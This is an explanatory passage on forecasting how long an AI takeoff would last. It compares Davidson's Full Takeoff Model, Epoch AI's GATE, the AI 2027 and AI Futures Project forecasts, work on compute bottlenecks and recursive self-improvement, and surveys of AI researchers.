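In his simulations, AI's help makes the whole crossing about 2.5 times as fast. A simplified calculation gives the same figure. It assumes that the automated share, x, rises evenly from 20% to 100% with each order of magnitude of effective compute, and that progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1−x). Each order of magnitude then takes 1−x times as long as it would without AI. The average of 1−x over that range is 0.4, and 1 divided by 0.4 is 2.5. If progress sped up by the cube of that factor instead, the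 crossing would be nearly eight times as fast. The strength of the bottlenecks could thus change the duration about threefold, even if the forecaster had the gap exactly right.

### From eight years to three

Davidson calls the complete version the Full Takeoff Model. At each time step, it calculates the size of the largest training run, the share of tasks that AI can automate as a result, and how much that automation adds to research and to the world economy. It then uses the better algorithms and chips and the larger budgets to calculate the next run.

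| Version of the calculation | Duration of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division, no help from AI | About 8 years |
| Full model, still with no help from AI | About 12 years |
| Full model with help from AI | About 5 years |
| Many simulations, which favour a smaller gap | About 4 years |
| The same, allowing for AI research being easier to automate than other work | About 3 years |

The full model gives a longer takeoff than the simple division because it includes more obstacles, such as the delay between designing better chips and producing them. AI's help then cuts the estimate from 12 years to about 5.

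The last two versions come from a Monte Carlo analysis, in which Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. He redrew any set of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Those sets tended to combine AGI that is easy to reach with a wide gap, which would put the 20% mark close to the AI that existed at the time. Removing them lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

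Takeoff is faster in the final version because automated research would already be speeding up progress when takeoff began. If takeoff is instead measured from AI that can automate 20% of AI research to AI that can automate all of it, it starts earlier, and its median length is 4.3 years.

| Percentile | Simulated duration (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | |
| 3rd | | 0.1 |
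| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |
| 99th | 28 | |

Published versions of the results differ, but the differences are small compared with the range in the table. Elsewhere in the report, Davidson gives the 90th percentile as about 11 years. The web page *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median duration of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045, compared with 2.9 years and 2043 in the report.

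Davidson adjusted the simulated results using his own judgment because he thought the model left out reasons for both shorter and longer takeoffs. The model assumes that AI improves smoothly with effective compute, but he saw about a 6% chance of a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Mainly for that reason, he added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. The model also ignores the time it takes to put AI to work, move people to new jobs and collect training data, so he generally lengthened takeoffs by about 30%. The two adjustments nearly cancel at the median but widen the range at both ends. He allowed for ordinary testing before release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow AI down.

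His final percentiles are therefore a judgement that starts from the model, and he describes them as "not robust". He separately estimates that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. Later models of software progress cover this question in more detail.

### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

In Davidson's model, the sooner AGI is within reach, the less time the world has between the 20% mark and full automation. One reason is that if AGI takes little compute to train, the gap in training compute between those two points can't be large. If training AGI took only 10^28 operations, that would be 3.5 orders of magnitude more than a run of 3 × 10^24, so the gap could be at most 3.5 orders of magnitude.

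The other reason is that if AI is easy to develop, the largest training run will still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins. A developer can then enlarge the run quickly by using a bigger share, without waiting for new factories. Davidson estimates that this share had room to grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude in 2023, but will have room to grow by only 1 to 2 by 2030.

His median requirement of 10^36 operations is higher than some other people's, so he also gave probabilities for a median of 10^31.

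| Takeoff lasts less than | Median requirement of 10^36 | Median requirement of 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

These are his personal probabilities. In the simulations, the lower requirement shortens the median duration from 2.9 years to 1.7 and moves the median date of AGI from 2043 to 2033.

A takeoff of more than ten years, by contrast, requires AGI to be very hard to develop, because AI that could add trillions of dollars a year to the economy would already attract enormous investment and speed up research. Davidson found it hard to get such a long takeoff from the model unless AGI needed at least 10^38 operations.

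Davidson uses the requirement for AGI to limit the gap, but people who expect a slow takeoff can reason in the other direction. If they have good reasons to expect a wide gap, they could conclude that AGI must be harder than he thinks. They can also point to chess, Go and checkers, where programs took decades to go from amateur to champion level. Davidson replies that investment in those games never surged, that AI did not help with the research, and that the relevant range is narrower because it covers only people who earn a living at a task. He still calls the conflict a very important topic for further investigation. His last reply seems the strongest, because the model weights tasks by what people earn doing them, and beginners are rarely paid to play chess.

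### Which inputs are measured

Davidson tested how much the duration changes when each input moves from a cautious to an aggressive value. The requirement for AGI matters most, followed by the gap, and nobody has measured either. The penalty for adding more researchers and how much software improves with more research come next. Researchers can study these two with historical data, though not precisely. The relative ease of automating AI research and the strength of the bottlenecks are also among the seven most important inputs, and their values are largely guesses.

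The better-measured inputs include the price of computation, chip-industry revenue and spending on hardware research. They determine how fast effective compute grows without AI's help, but that is only one part of the calculation, so a forecaster who knew them all exactly still could not say whether takeoff will last one year or ten.

The curve that links effective compute to automation is also uncertain, and changing it can produce odd results. In the interactive version, raising the requirement for full automation while leaving the requirement for 20% unchanged can make investors wake up to AI's potential sooner. This probably happens because the model stretches one curve over all tasks, so making the last tasks harder makes the earliest ones easier, though nothing about the economy suggests that this should be true.

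The model has no separate input for training data. Takeoff will be slower than the model's estimate if good data take a long time to gather, and could be faster if developers can produce them quickly. Davidson suggests a fuller model might have a gap that developers could cross with either more computation or better data.

Delays in using AI would slow takeoff. If companies are slow to adopt early systems, those systems contribute less to research, and AGI arrives later. Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research than elsewhere, because it is less regulated and there are no customers to reassure.

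The largest possible gain depends heavily on the assumption that workers move at once to the remaining tasks. If they can't move, those tasks get no extra labour, and the maximum falls from the cube of 1/(1−x) to its square. With 75% of tasks automated (x = 0.75), it is 16-fold instead of 64-fold.

One reviewer gave Davidson five reasons to expect AGI later. The reviewer argued that AI-generated text and copyright lawsuits could reduce the supply of usable training data; that language models lacked common sense; that automation would add less to economic growth than in Davidson's model; that extra researchers would help less; and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Davidson thought the review made many good points and encouraged the reviewer to publish it. He replied that developers might use synthetic data, that investors could spend a larger share of world output on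 AI even if output grew slowly, and that new talent would enter the field.

The argument about extra researchers bears most directly on duration. In Davidson's model, doubling research makes progress about 1.6 (2^0.7) times as fast. The reviewer preferred an exponent of 0.1, which makes progress only 7% faster with each doubling, and found that this change delayed full automation by five years. That exponent may be too low for AI assistance, because a tool that makes each researcher twice as fast does not add people who duplicate one another's work.

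The argument about common sense has weakened as language models have improved. Kokotajlo wrote for the AI Futures Project in December 2025 that AI had overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years. He still thought two limitations might hold it back, one in learning continually from experience and the other in learning from as little data as people do.

### GATE, a successor from Epoch AI

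Davidson's model makes spending on AI grow faster once investors recognize its economic potential, without working out how much they would want to spend. He calls this assumption "hacky". Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the world economy, replaces the assumption with an economic calculation. An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to give a representative household the most benefit over time. Expanding chip production quickly costs extra, because factories take years to build.

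The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), takes the idea of the gap from Davidson and, as Davidson does, assumes that the automated share rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude of effective compute. According to Epoch AI's documentation, full automation requires 10^36.5 operations by default, a figure again taken from Cotra's biological anchors. The default gap is 55% of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and that requirement, or about 6 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls the evidence for the gap's size weak. It also reused Davidson's estimate of the returns to hardware research, so agreement between the two models is not independent confirmation.

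Some of GATE's other defaults are less favourable to a fast takeoff. Its bottlenecks are slightly tighter, with ρ at −0.65, so automating 75% of tasks raises the combined labour input at most 34-fold instead of 64-fold. Its exponent for extra research spending is 0.14, much closer to the reviewer's 0.1 than to Davidson's 0.7, though it also allows for research getting more expensive as spending rises.

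Even so, with cautious assumptions, the world in the model has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent rate of about 3% a year, and the gains arrive over roughly a decade. Explosive growth begins well before AI can do most tasks, which surprised Epoch AI.

These results are hard to believe as forecasts because the planner knows in advance that AI will eventually automate everything. It therefore immediately puts about 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts were astonished by another default result, world growth of 23% in 2027. Users can switch on an option that makes investors uncertain how much AI can automate, which slows both investment and growth.

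GATE also has no separate input for data, and it lets AI replace physical labour without modelling the robots this would require. Epoch AI recommends using the model for qualitative patterns and says its outputs are not the organisation's forecasts. Someone estimating the length of takeoff can therefore best use GATE to test Davidson's assumption about spending. It shows that investors who expected full automation would spend far more, and far earlier, than he assumed, but not whether investors will expect full automation.

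### What happened to the inputs by 2026

Several of Davidson's inputs soon proved too low. Under his best guesses, investors would recognize AI's economic potential in about 2034, but Epoch AI estimates that major AI companies were already spending about $200 billion a year in 2024. Davidson also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two and a half years. He called this conservative, because most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years, and said a more aggressive figure would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

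The AI Futures Project reports that the model originally predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's settings, and that updated inputs move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. A correction of about a decade after less than three years is a serious failure of the predicted dates, but most of it comes from inputs that people could measure, and the model's structure did not change.

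The effect on duration is less clear. In an update of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, or slightly more than 1 order of magnitude. At that rate, developers would cross a gap of 4 orders of magnitude in about four years without help from AI, compared with about eight years in Davidson's simple division. If AI's help still sped this up 2.5 times, takeoff would last about a year and a half.

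That calculation assumes that compute will keep growing at its recent rate, but growth may slow. Some of the recent growth came from using a larger share of the world's chips for the largest training runs, and that share can only rise so far. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow because larger expansions take longer to arrange. A developer can rent a modest amount of computing power within days, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year.

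Estimates of algorithmic progress are also uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the computation needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. These figures also include gains from better data. Measured software progress may therefore already include the data missing from Davidson's model, and a forecaster who added a separate allowance for data could count the same gains twice.

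The gap remains the weakest input. Davidson's plausible range for it is 1 to 8 orders of magnitude, so even at a constant speed of 1 order of magnitude a year, takeoff could last anywhere from one year to eight. Narrowing that range would take evidence of how much harder the last cognitive tasks are to automate than the first fifth, which better measurements of chips, budgets and algorithms would not provide.

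## Calculating the duration from automated AI research

In Davidson's 2023 model, AI research is one of many kinds of work that AI gradually takes over. Other forecasters concentrate on AI research because it determines how fast AI improves. Once AI can do this research, each improvement also produces a better researcher, which may find the next improvement sooner. The result could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving its software, without more hardware. But improvements also tend to get harder to find, so progress could slow down instead.

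### Whether each doubling is quicker than the last

Suppose that each doubling of AI's capability takes b times as long as the doubling before it. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹) = T × (1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b)

months. When b is exactly 1, the total is simply n × T. The table applies this to an invented takeoff of ten doublings, the first of which takes four months.

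| b | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 days | 13 months |
| 0.9 | 1.5 months | 26 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.1 | 9 months | 5.3 years |
| 1.2 | 21 months | 8.7 years |

Nobody has measured b directly, yet moving it from 0.7 to 1.2 turns a takeoff of about a year into one of almost nine.

The value of b also determines how much the definition of superintelligence matters. If b is 0.7 and superintelligence turns out to need twenty doublings instead of ten, the extra ten take only eleven more days. If b is 1.2, they take another 53 years. (Progress can't accelerate for ever, since software must eventually reach a limit, but that limit may lie well beyond superintelligence.)

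Two effects determine b. Improvements get harder to find, which lengthens each doubling, while the AI looking for them gets better, which shortens it. Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. If software that is twice as good does research twice as fast, then

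b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Davidson's 2023 figure for r in software was 1.25. At that value, b is about 0.87 and the ten doublings take 23 months. If r were 0.8, they would take more than eight years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this long before anyone built a detailed model. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that returns to improving a mind don't diminish sharply, since a brain a few times larger than a chimpanzee's was enough for science and technology. He expected AI that improves itself to pull ahead quickly. Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution had not been selecting for technological ability, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness. He argued that AI slightly worse at AI research would come before AI that excels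 at it, so the world would already be changing fast when the better version arrived. Neither argument gives a value for b, but Christiano's gives a reason to count the help AI provides before it can do all the research, as the later models do.

### Davidson's estimates of 2023 and 2025

Davidson's 2023 model explains why he expected less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, unless people deliberately slowed AI down. By the time AI can do every cognitive task, it has already been speeding up research for some time. Once no task needs a human, the shortage of human labour no longer holds back the tasks that AI could already do.

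The estimate depends on a fast start as well as a favourable r. With b at 0.87, ten doublings fit into a year only if the first takes about two months. Epoch AI found that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, which means it doubled every seven and a half months, so research would have to start out nearly four times as fast. Millions of AI researchers might well achieve this, but only if they have enough computing power for their experiments.

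Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated software progress once AI can fully automate AI research, holding computing power fixed. The simulation depends on three uncertain quantities: how much software progress speeds up as soon as developers deploy such AI, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

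These figures measure how much progress happens in a year. To turn them into a duration for takeoff, a forecaster has to decide how far superintelligence is from the AI that marks the start of takeoff. The chance of covering that distance within a year is about 60% if it is three years of ordinary progress, and about 20% if it is ten.

The limits of software are the most speculative input. The paper bases its estimate on interviews about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, and other people then reviewed the answers. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, one author accepts as fair the claim that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulation's range, and agrees that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. Widening the range would affect the chance of ten years' progress in one year more than the chance of three years' progress in one,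 because a distant limit has little effect early in an explosion.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) calculated the duration from a series of milestones rather than a number of doublings. They estimated how many years human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided by how much AI would speed up the research. They assumed that computing power for training stays fixed.

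They measure takeoff from the arrival of the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder that the AI Futures Project later adopted. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run thirty times as many of these AI coders as it has human researchers, each completing coding tasks thirty times as fast as its best engineer. The next milestone is an AI that can do everything the best human researcher can, with the same advantages in speed and numbers, and the one after that is an AI vastly better than any human at AI research.

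| Step | Years for humans alone (median) | 80% range | AI's speed-up, start to end of step | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (but a 15% chance of 0) | 1.5 to 10 | 5 to 25 | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

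The last column is a simplified calculation in which the speed-up grows by a constant percentage with each human-year of progress. In this calculation, 118 years of human work take about ten months. The forecasters also ran their own simulation, which draws each quantity at random. They assumed a median date of March 2027 for the coder and got a median of April 2028 for superintelligence.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that superhuman coders would make coding about a hundred times as fast, but research as a whole only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and choose the next experiments. For the first step, to a superhuman researcher, they gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be one. If it only lacked training that cost no more than its own, they thought humans might need two years to supply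 it. If the missing skills needed more expensive training or a scientific advance, their median estimate for humans was about five years.

The later steps are much less certain. An 80% range from 2.4 years to a million years is too wide to constrain the forecast much, and the resulting range for superintelligence is June 2027 to after 2100. So if computing power stays fixed, the forecast implies at least a 10% chance that the explosion stalls and superintelligence is most of a century away. Four forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a longer median for the first step, 0.55 years instead of 0.3.

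Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the takeoff forecast helped to place the scenario's milestones but mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. The team finished the forecast late, and making the scenario's takeoff twice as fast or slow would have required a lot of rewriting. The agreement between the forecast and the scenario is therefore not an independent check on either.

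### The AI Futures Model and research taste

When the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025, it calculated that the old one had implied r values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, which put b between 0.64 and 0.78, or about 0.7. The forecasters had obtained r crudely, by working backwards from their own guess of how long humans would need for the first step.

The new model estimates b from research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Once AI does all the coding, more coding adds little, because the company can run only as many experiments as its chips allow. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The forecasters therefore ask whether improvements in taste, with no extra chips or coding, would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take less time than the last.

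Three quantities determine the answer:

- how much more value a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one does;
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows;
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

In the median case b is 1.2, so taste alone would not produce an explosion. In 38% of simulations b is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7, the value implied by the old forecast. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. The forecasters based that estimate on how fast AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. This evidence is indirect, because playing a game or answering exam questions may have little in common with choosing experiments.

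A b of 1.2 does not mean that takeoff lasts most of a decade, because the model also includes growth in computing power and some continuing benefit from automated coding. It gives a 38% chance of going from superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as the old forecast's median. (This happens to equal the share of simulations in which b is below 1, but it is a separate result.)

With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast. He raised the three-year figure more because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in the wider economy, which would take time to have an effect. He also thought that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. In the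 interview he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps more.

Readers can't calculate the median time between two milestones by subtracting one published median date from the other. Lifland's median date was 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually everything, but his median time between the two was about 1.25 years. Suppose, for example, that takeoff is equally likely to start in 2028 and last one year, start in 2032 and last eight years, or start in 2036 and last one year. The median start is then 2032 and the median end is 2037, five years apart, but the median duration is one year.

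In the model, early takeoffs are more likely to be fast. Among simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below the old forecast's, twice the share in all simulations. This is partly because the forecasters assumed that AI which improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at taste. Kokotajlo suspected that in some cases a late takeoff might be the faster one. Companies would have accumulated enormous numbers of chips by then, and the first method that works might be so wasteful that AI could soon improve it a great deal.

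In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project made two changes to its model that have opposite effects on the length of takeoff. One makes takeoff somewhat slower, because the model now simulates the leading company's training runs to account for the time they take. The fastest cases change most. In the ten-doubling example, if training makes every doubling take at least two months, the total rises from 13 months to 23 at b = 0.7 but stays the same at b = 1.2.

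The other change came from new evidence about AI's research taste. In the interview, Lifland had called the speed at which this taste improves the most important input for a fast explosion, and said that essentially nobody had studied it in public. P-Zero Research then tested AI on research-taste tasks with checkable answers, and preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts. Lifland responded by raising his estimate of how quickly taste improves by about a tenth, and his estimate of a top researcher's advantage over a median one from 3.7-fold to 4-fold. Tasks with checkable answers may test the easier part of taste, so the result is weaker evidence about AI that has to set a research agenda.

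According to a footnote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model may omit other delays. One of the forecasters made two adjustments to the simulated takeoffs, both based on guesses. He allowed for missing delays by giving every takeoff a 25% chance of lasting at least six months, whatever the model's equations implied. He also put random upper limits of two, five or ten years on most takeoffs to represent the automation of chip-making.

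### Whether experiments hold research back

A software intelligence explosion has to happen with roughly the chips that already exist. If progress depends on testing ideas in large experiments, a company with a million brilliant AI researchers could still make little progress, because nearly all of them would be waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this objection into something they could estimate. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

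θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ,

where K is computing power for research, L is human and AI labour, and F combines the two into research effort. The exponent φ captures whether ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ is a constant. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution between K and L, which measures how easily one can take the place of the other. They found the conditions for explosive growth when K stays fixed and AI can do all of the labour.

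| Elasticity of substitution | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (labour can replace compute) | φ + λ > 1 |
| Below 1 (each needs the other) | φ > 1 |

The upper condition is the counterpart of r > 1. Epoch AI researchers had estimated it from historical data, and Whitfill and Wu describe those estimates as compatible with an explosion but imperfect and mixed across fields. The lower condition is much harder to meet. If φ were above 1, even a fixed number of human researchers with fixed computing power would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

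The elasticity estimate uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. That pattern gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute seem to be good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then changed only the measure of K. Useful experiments may have to grow with the best models, so they counted how many experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest model. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. With this measure, the same 27 data points give an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

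The data aren't good enough to show which of the two versions is right. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu therefore took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the version with near-frontier experiments, this assumes that the number of experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. They also had to guess many of the wages and the mix of chips.

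Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient. A company whose software is ten times as efficient can run ten times as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips, so the compute bottleneck eases as AI improves.

The reply works if experiments of a fixed size remain informative. But Whitfill and Wu point out in a footnote that it fails if researchers must test ideas near the scale of the best model, because better algorithms raise the effective size of that model as much as they raise the effective computing power for research. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore stays the same. So the dispute depends largely on how well small experiments predict what happens at large scale. AI might also become better than people at predicting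 this, which would effectively multiply the number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume in their conditions that this does not happen.

A bottleneck that appears partway through can matter as much as one present from the start. With Davidson's r of 1.25 and a first doubling that takes four months, ten doublings take 23 months if there is no bottleneck. If a shortage of computing power stops research effort from growing after the fifth doubling, each later doubling takes 1.74 times as long as the one before, and the total is eight years. The first 15 months would look the same in both cases.

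**Tasks that only humans can do.** Until AI can do all of the research, human labour can be a bottleneck in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, research capacity is limited even with unlimited effective compute. The limit has the same form as the largest gain from automation in Davidson's 2023 model. With his guess for the strength of bottlenecks, it is a thousand times what humans could do alone when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and a million times at 99%. In the most pessimistic case, where no amount of one task makes up for a lack of another, it is only ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Whether the last few tasks delay takeoff therefore depends almost as much on how well other tasks can substitute for them as on how many remain.

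### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why fully automating AI research is not enough to set off an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines would certainly set one off. The paper looks at each loop by which better algorithms lead to still better ones, and calculates its strength by multiplying the strengths of the links along it. For example, if a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up the search for new algorithms by 0.8%, the loop's strength is 0.4. Progress accelerates without extra chips or people only if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, which is equivalent to b being below 1.

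Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, productivity would grow fourfold at 15% but only 2.4-fold at 9%. But they also find ample evidence that the effect has been growing, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

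The estimate is only as reliable as its data, and engineers may overstate how much AI helps them. The loops could also weaken after acceleration has begun if chips, data or human labour run short, producing a spurt of growth instead of an explosion. And AI might become much better at the narrow work of optimising algorithms without improving nearly as much at other valuable tasks. In that case, a short doubling time in AI research would be weak evidence of how soon AI will surpass people at everything else.

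Failing the test doesn't mean that takeoff will be slow, because the test holds the supply of chips and people fixed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The simpler model extends current growth in computing power and algorithmic progress, and does not rely on fully automated coding or superhuman research taste. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times as high as it would otherwise be, and AI is a thousand to ten million times as efficient. With ordinary growth in chips, very powerful AI could therefore arrive within several years, even if software improvements alone never lead to explosive progress.

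### Why the models disagree

The forecasters all know the same history of benchmarks, chips and algorithms, but they disagree about when to start measuring takeoff, whether computing power grows, and what to treat as the source of acceleration.

| Forecast | Starting point | Computing power | Main basis for the speed of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Fully automated AI research | Fixed | Trends in algorithmic efficiency | About 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under 1 year |
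| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Fixed | Guesses of how long humans would need | Median of about 1 year to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025, Lifland's inputs | Automated Coder | Growing | How quickly AI's research taste improves | 26% chance of superintelligence in under 1 year, 43% in under 3 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI of 2026 | Fixed | Engineers' reports of AI's help | Not yet self-sustaining |

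A forecaster can easily remove some of these differences by running the AI Futures Model from a later milestone or holding its computing power fixed. The choice of what drives improvement is harder to reconcile. The trend in algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation developers need for the same performance, but not how much more capable AI becomes with the same computation, so Davidson and Houlden had to adjust their estimate upwards. They also express every gain as a number of extra researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project thinks this unit is unnatural, because a researcher with much better judgment is not equivalent to many ordinary ones. Its own measure avoids that problem but had almost no direct data to support it in 2025.

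Kokotajlo concluded in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the value of particular inputs. He expected little such evidence in the following year, and he trusted the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates. The work on compute bottlenecks supports his view of the modeling disputes, since Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data when they redefined one input. He was somewhat too pessimistic about the evidence, because the evaluation of research taste came within months. But that evaluation changed only forecasts that use taste as an input. It would barely change Davidson and Houlden's estimate, which depends mainly on algorithmic efficiency.

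## Asking experts, forecasters and markets

Models of takeoff depend on inputs that nobody has measured, so a forecaster might instead ask other people how long takeoff will last. Most surveys about AI cover only when it will reach some level of ability, and the few that cover the time between levels have produced conflicting estimates. AI researchers' answers imply a decade or two between human-level AI and superintelligence, while users of one forecasting website expect less than three years.

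### AI researchers since 2012

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, before today's language models. The researchers sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that AI could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then estimated the chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years after that, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

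| Group | Replies | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |

The overall figure is as high as 75% in large part because 42% of the replies came from the second group, whose members attended conferences for people committed to building AGI. The average of the four groups' medians is only 64%.

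AI Impacts has since surveyed far more people, all of whom had published in leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the last of which had 2,778 respondents. The surveys define human-level AI as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a more demanding definition than Müller and Bostrom's. Each respondent received one of three questions about what would follow human-level AI, so each question had about 300 answers in 2023.

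AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* included a question about AI "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, and another about whether global technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten.

| After human-level AI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
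| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The third question described an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2023, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports almost the same split for 2016.

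Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier, but these median answers about what comes after it stayed the same. They may think the date of human-level AI has little to do with what follows. They may also be choosing round numbers for a question they have not worked through.

To compare these percentages with forecasts in years, we can use the formula from the semi-informative prior, in which a process with a median length of m years has a t/(m+t) chance of ending within t years. A median of 20 years gives 9% within two years and 60% within thirty, almost exactly the 2023 answers for vastly better AI. A median of eight years gives 20% and 79%, which matches the answers for faster technology. Two points are too few to confirm that the answers follow this curve, and the median answers to two questions may not describe any one respondent. Still,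 a median of about 20 years is far longer than the gap Davidson expects between AGI and superintelligence, which is less than a year.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, still described the results as coming soon.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The 2023 survey had two questions about when human-level AI would arrive. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

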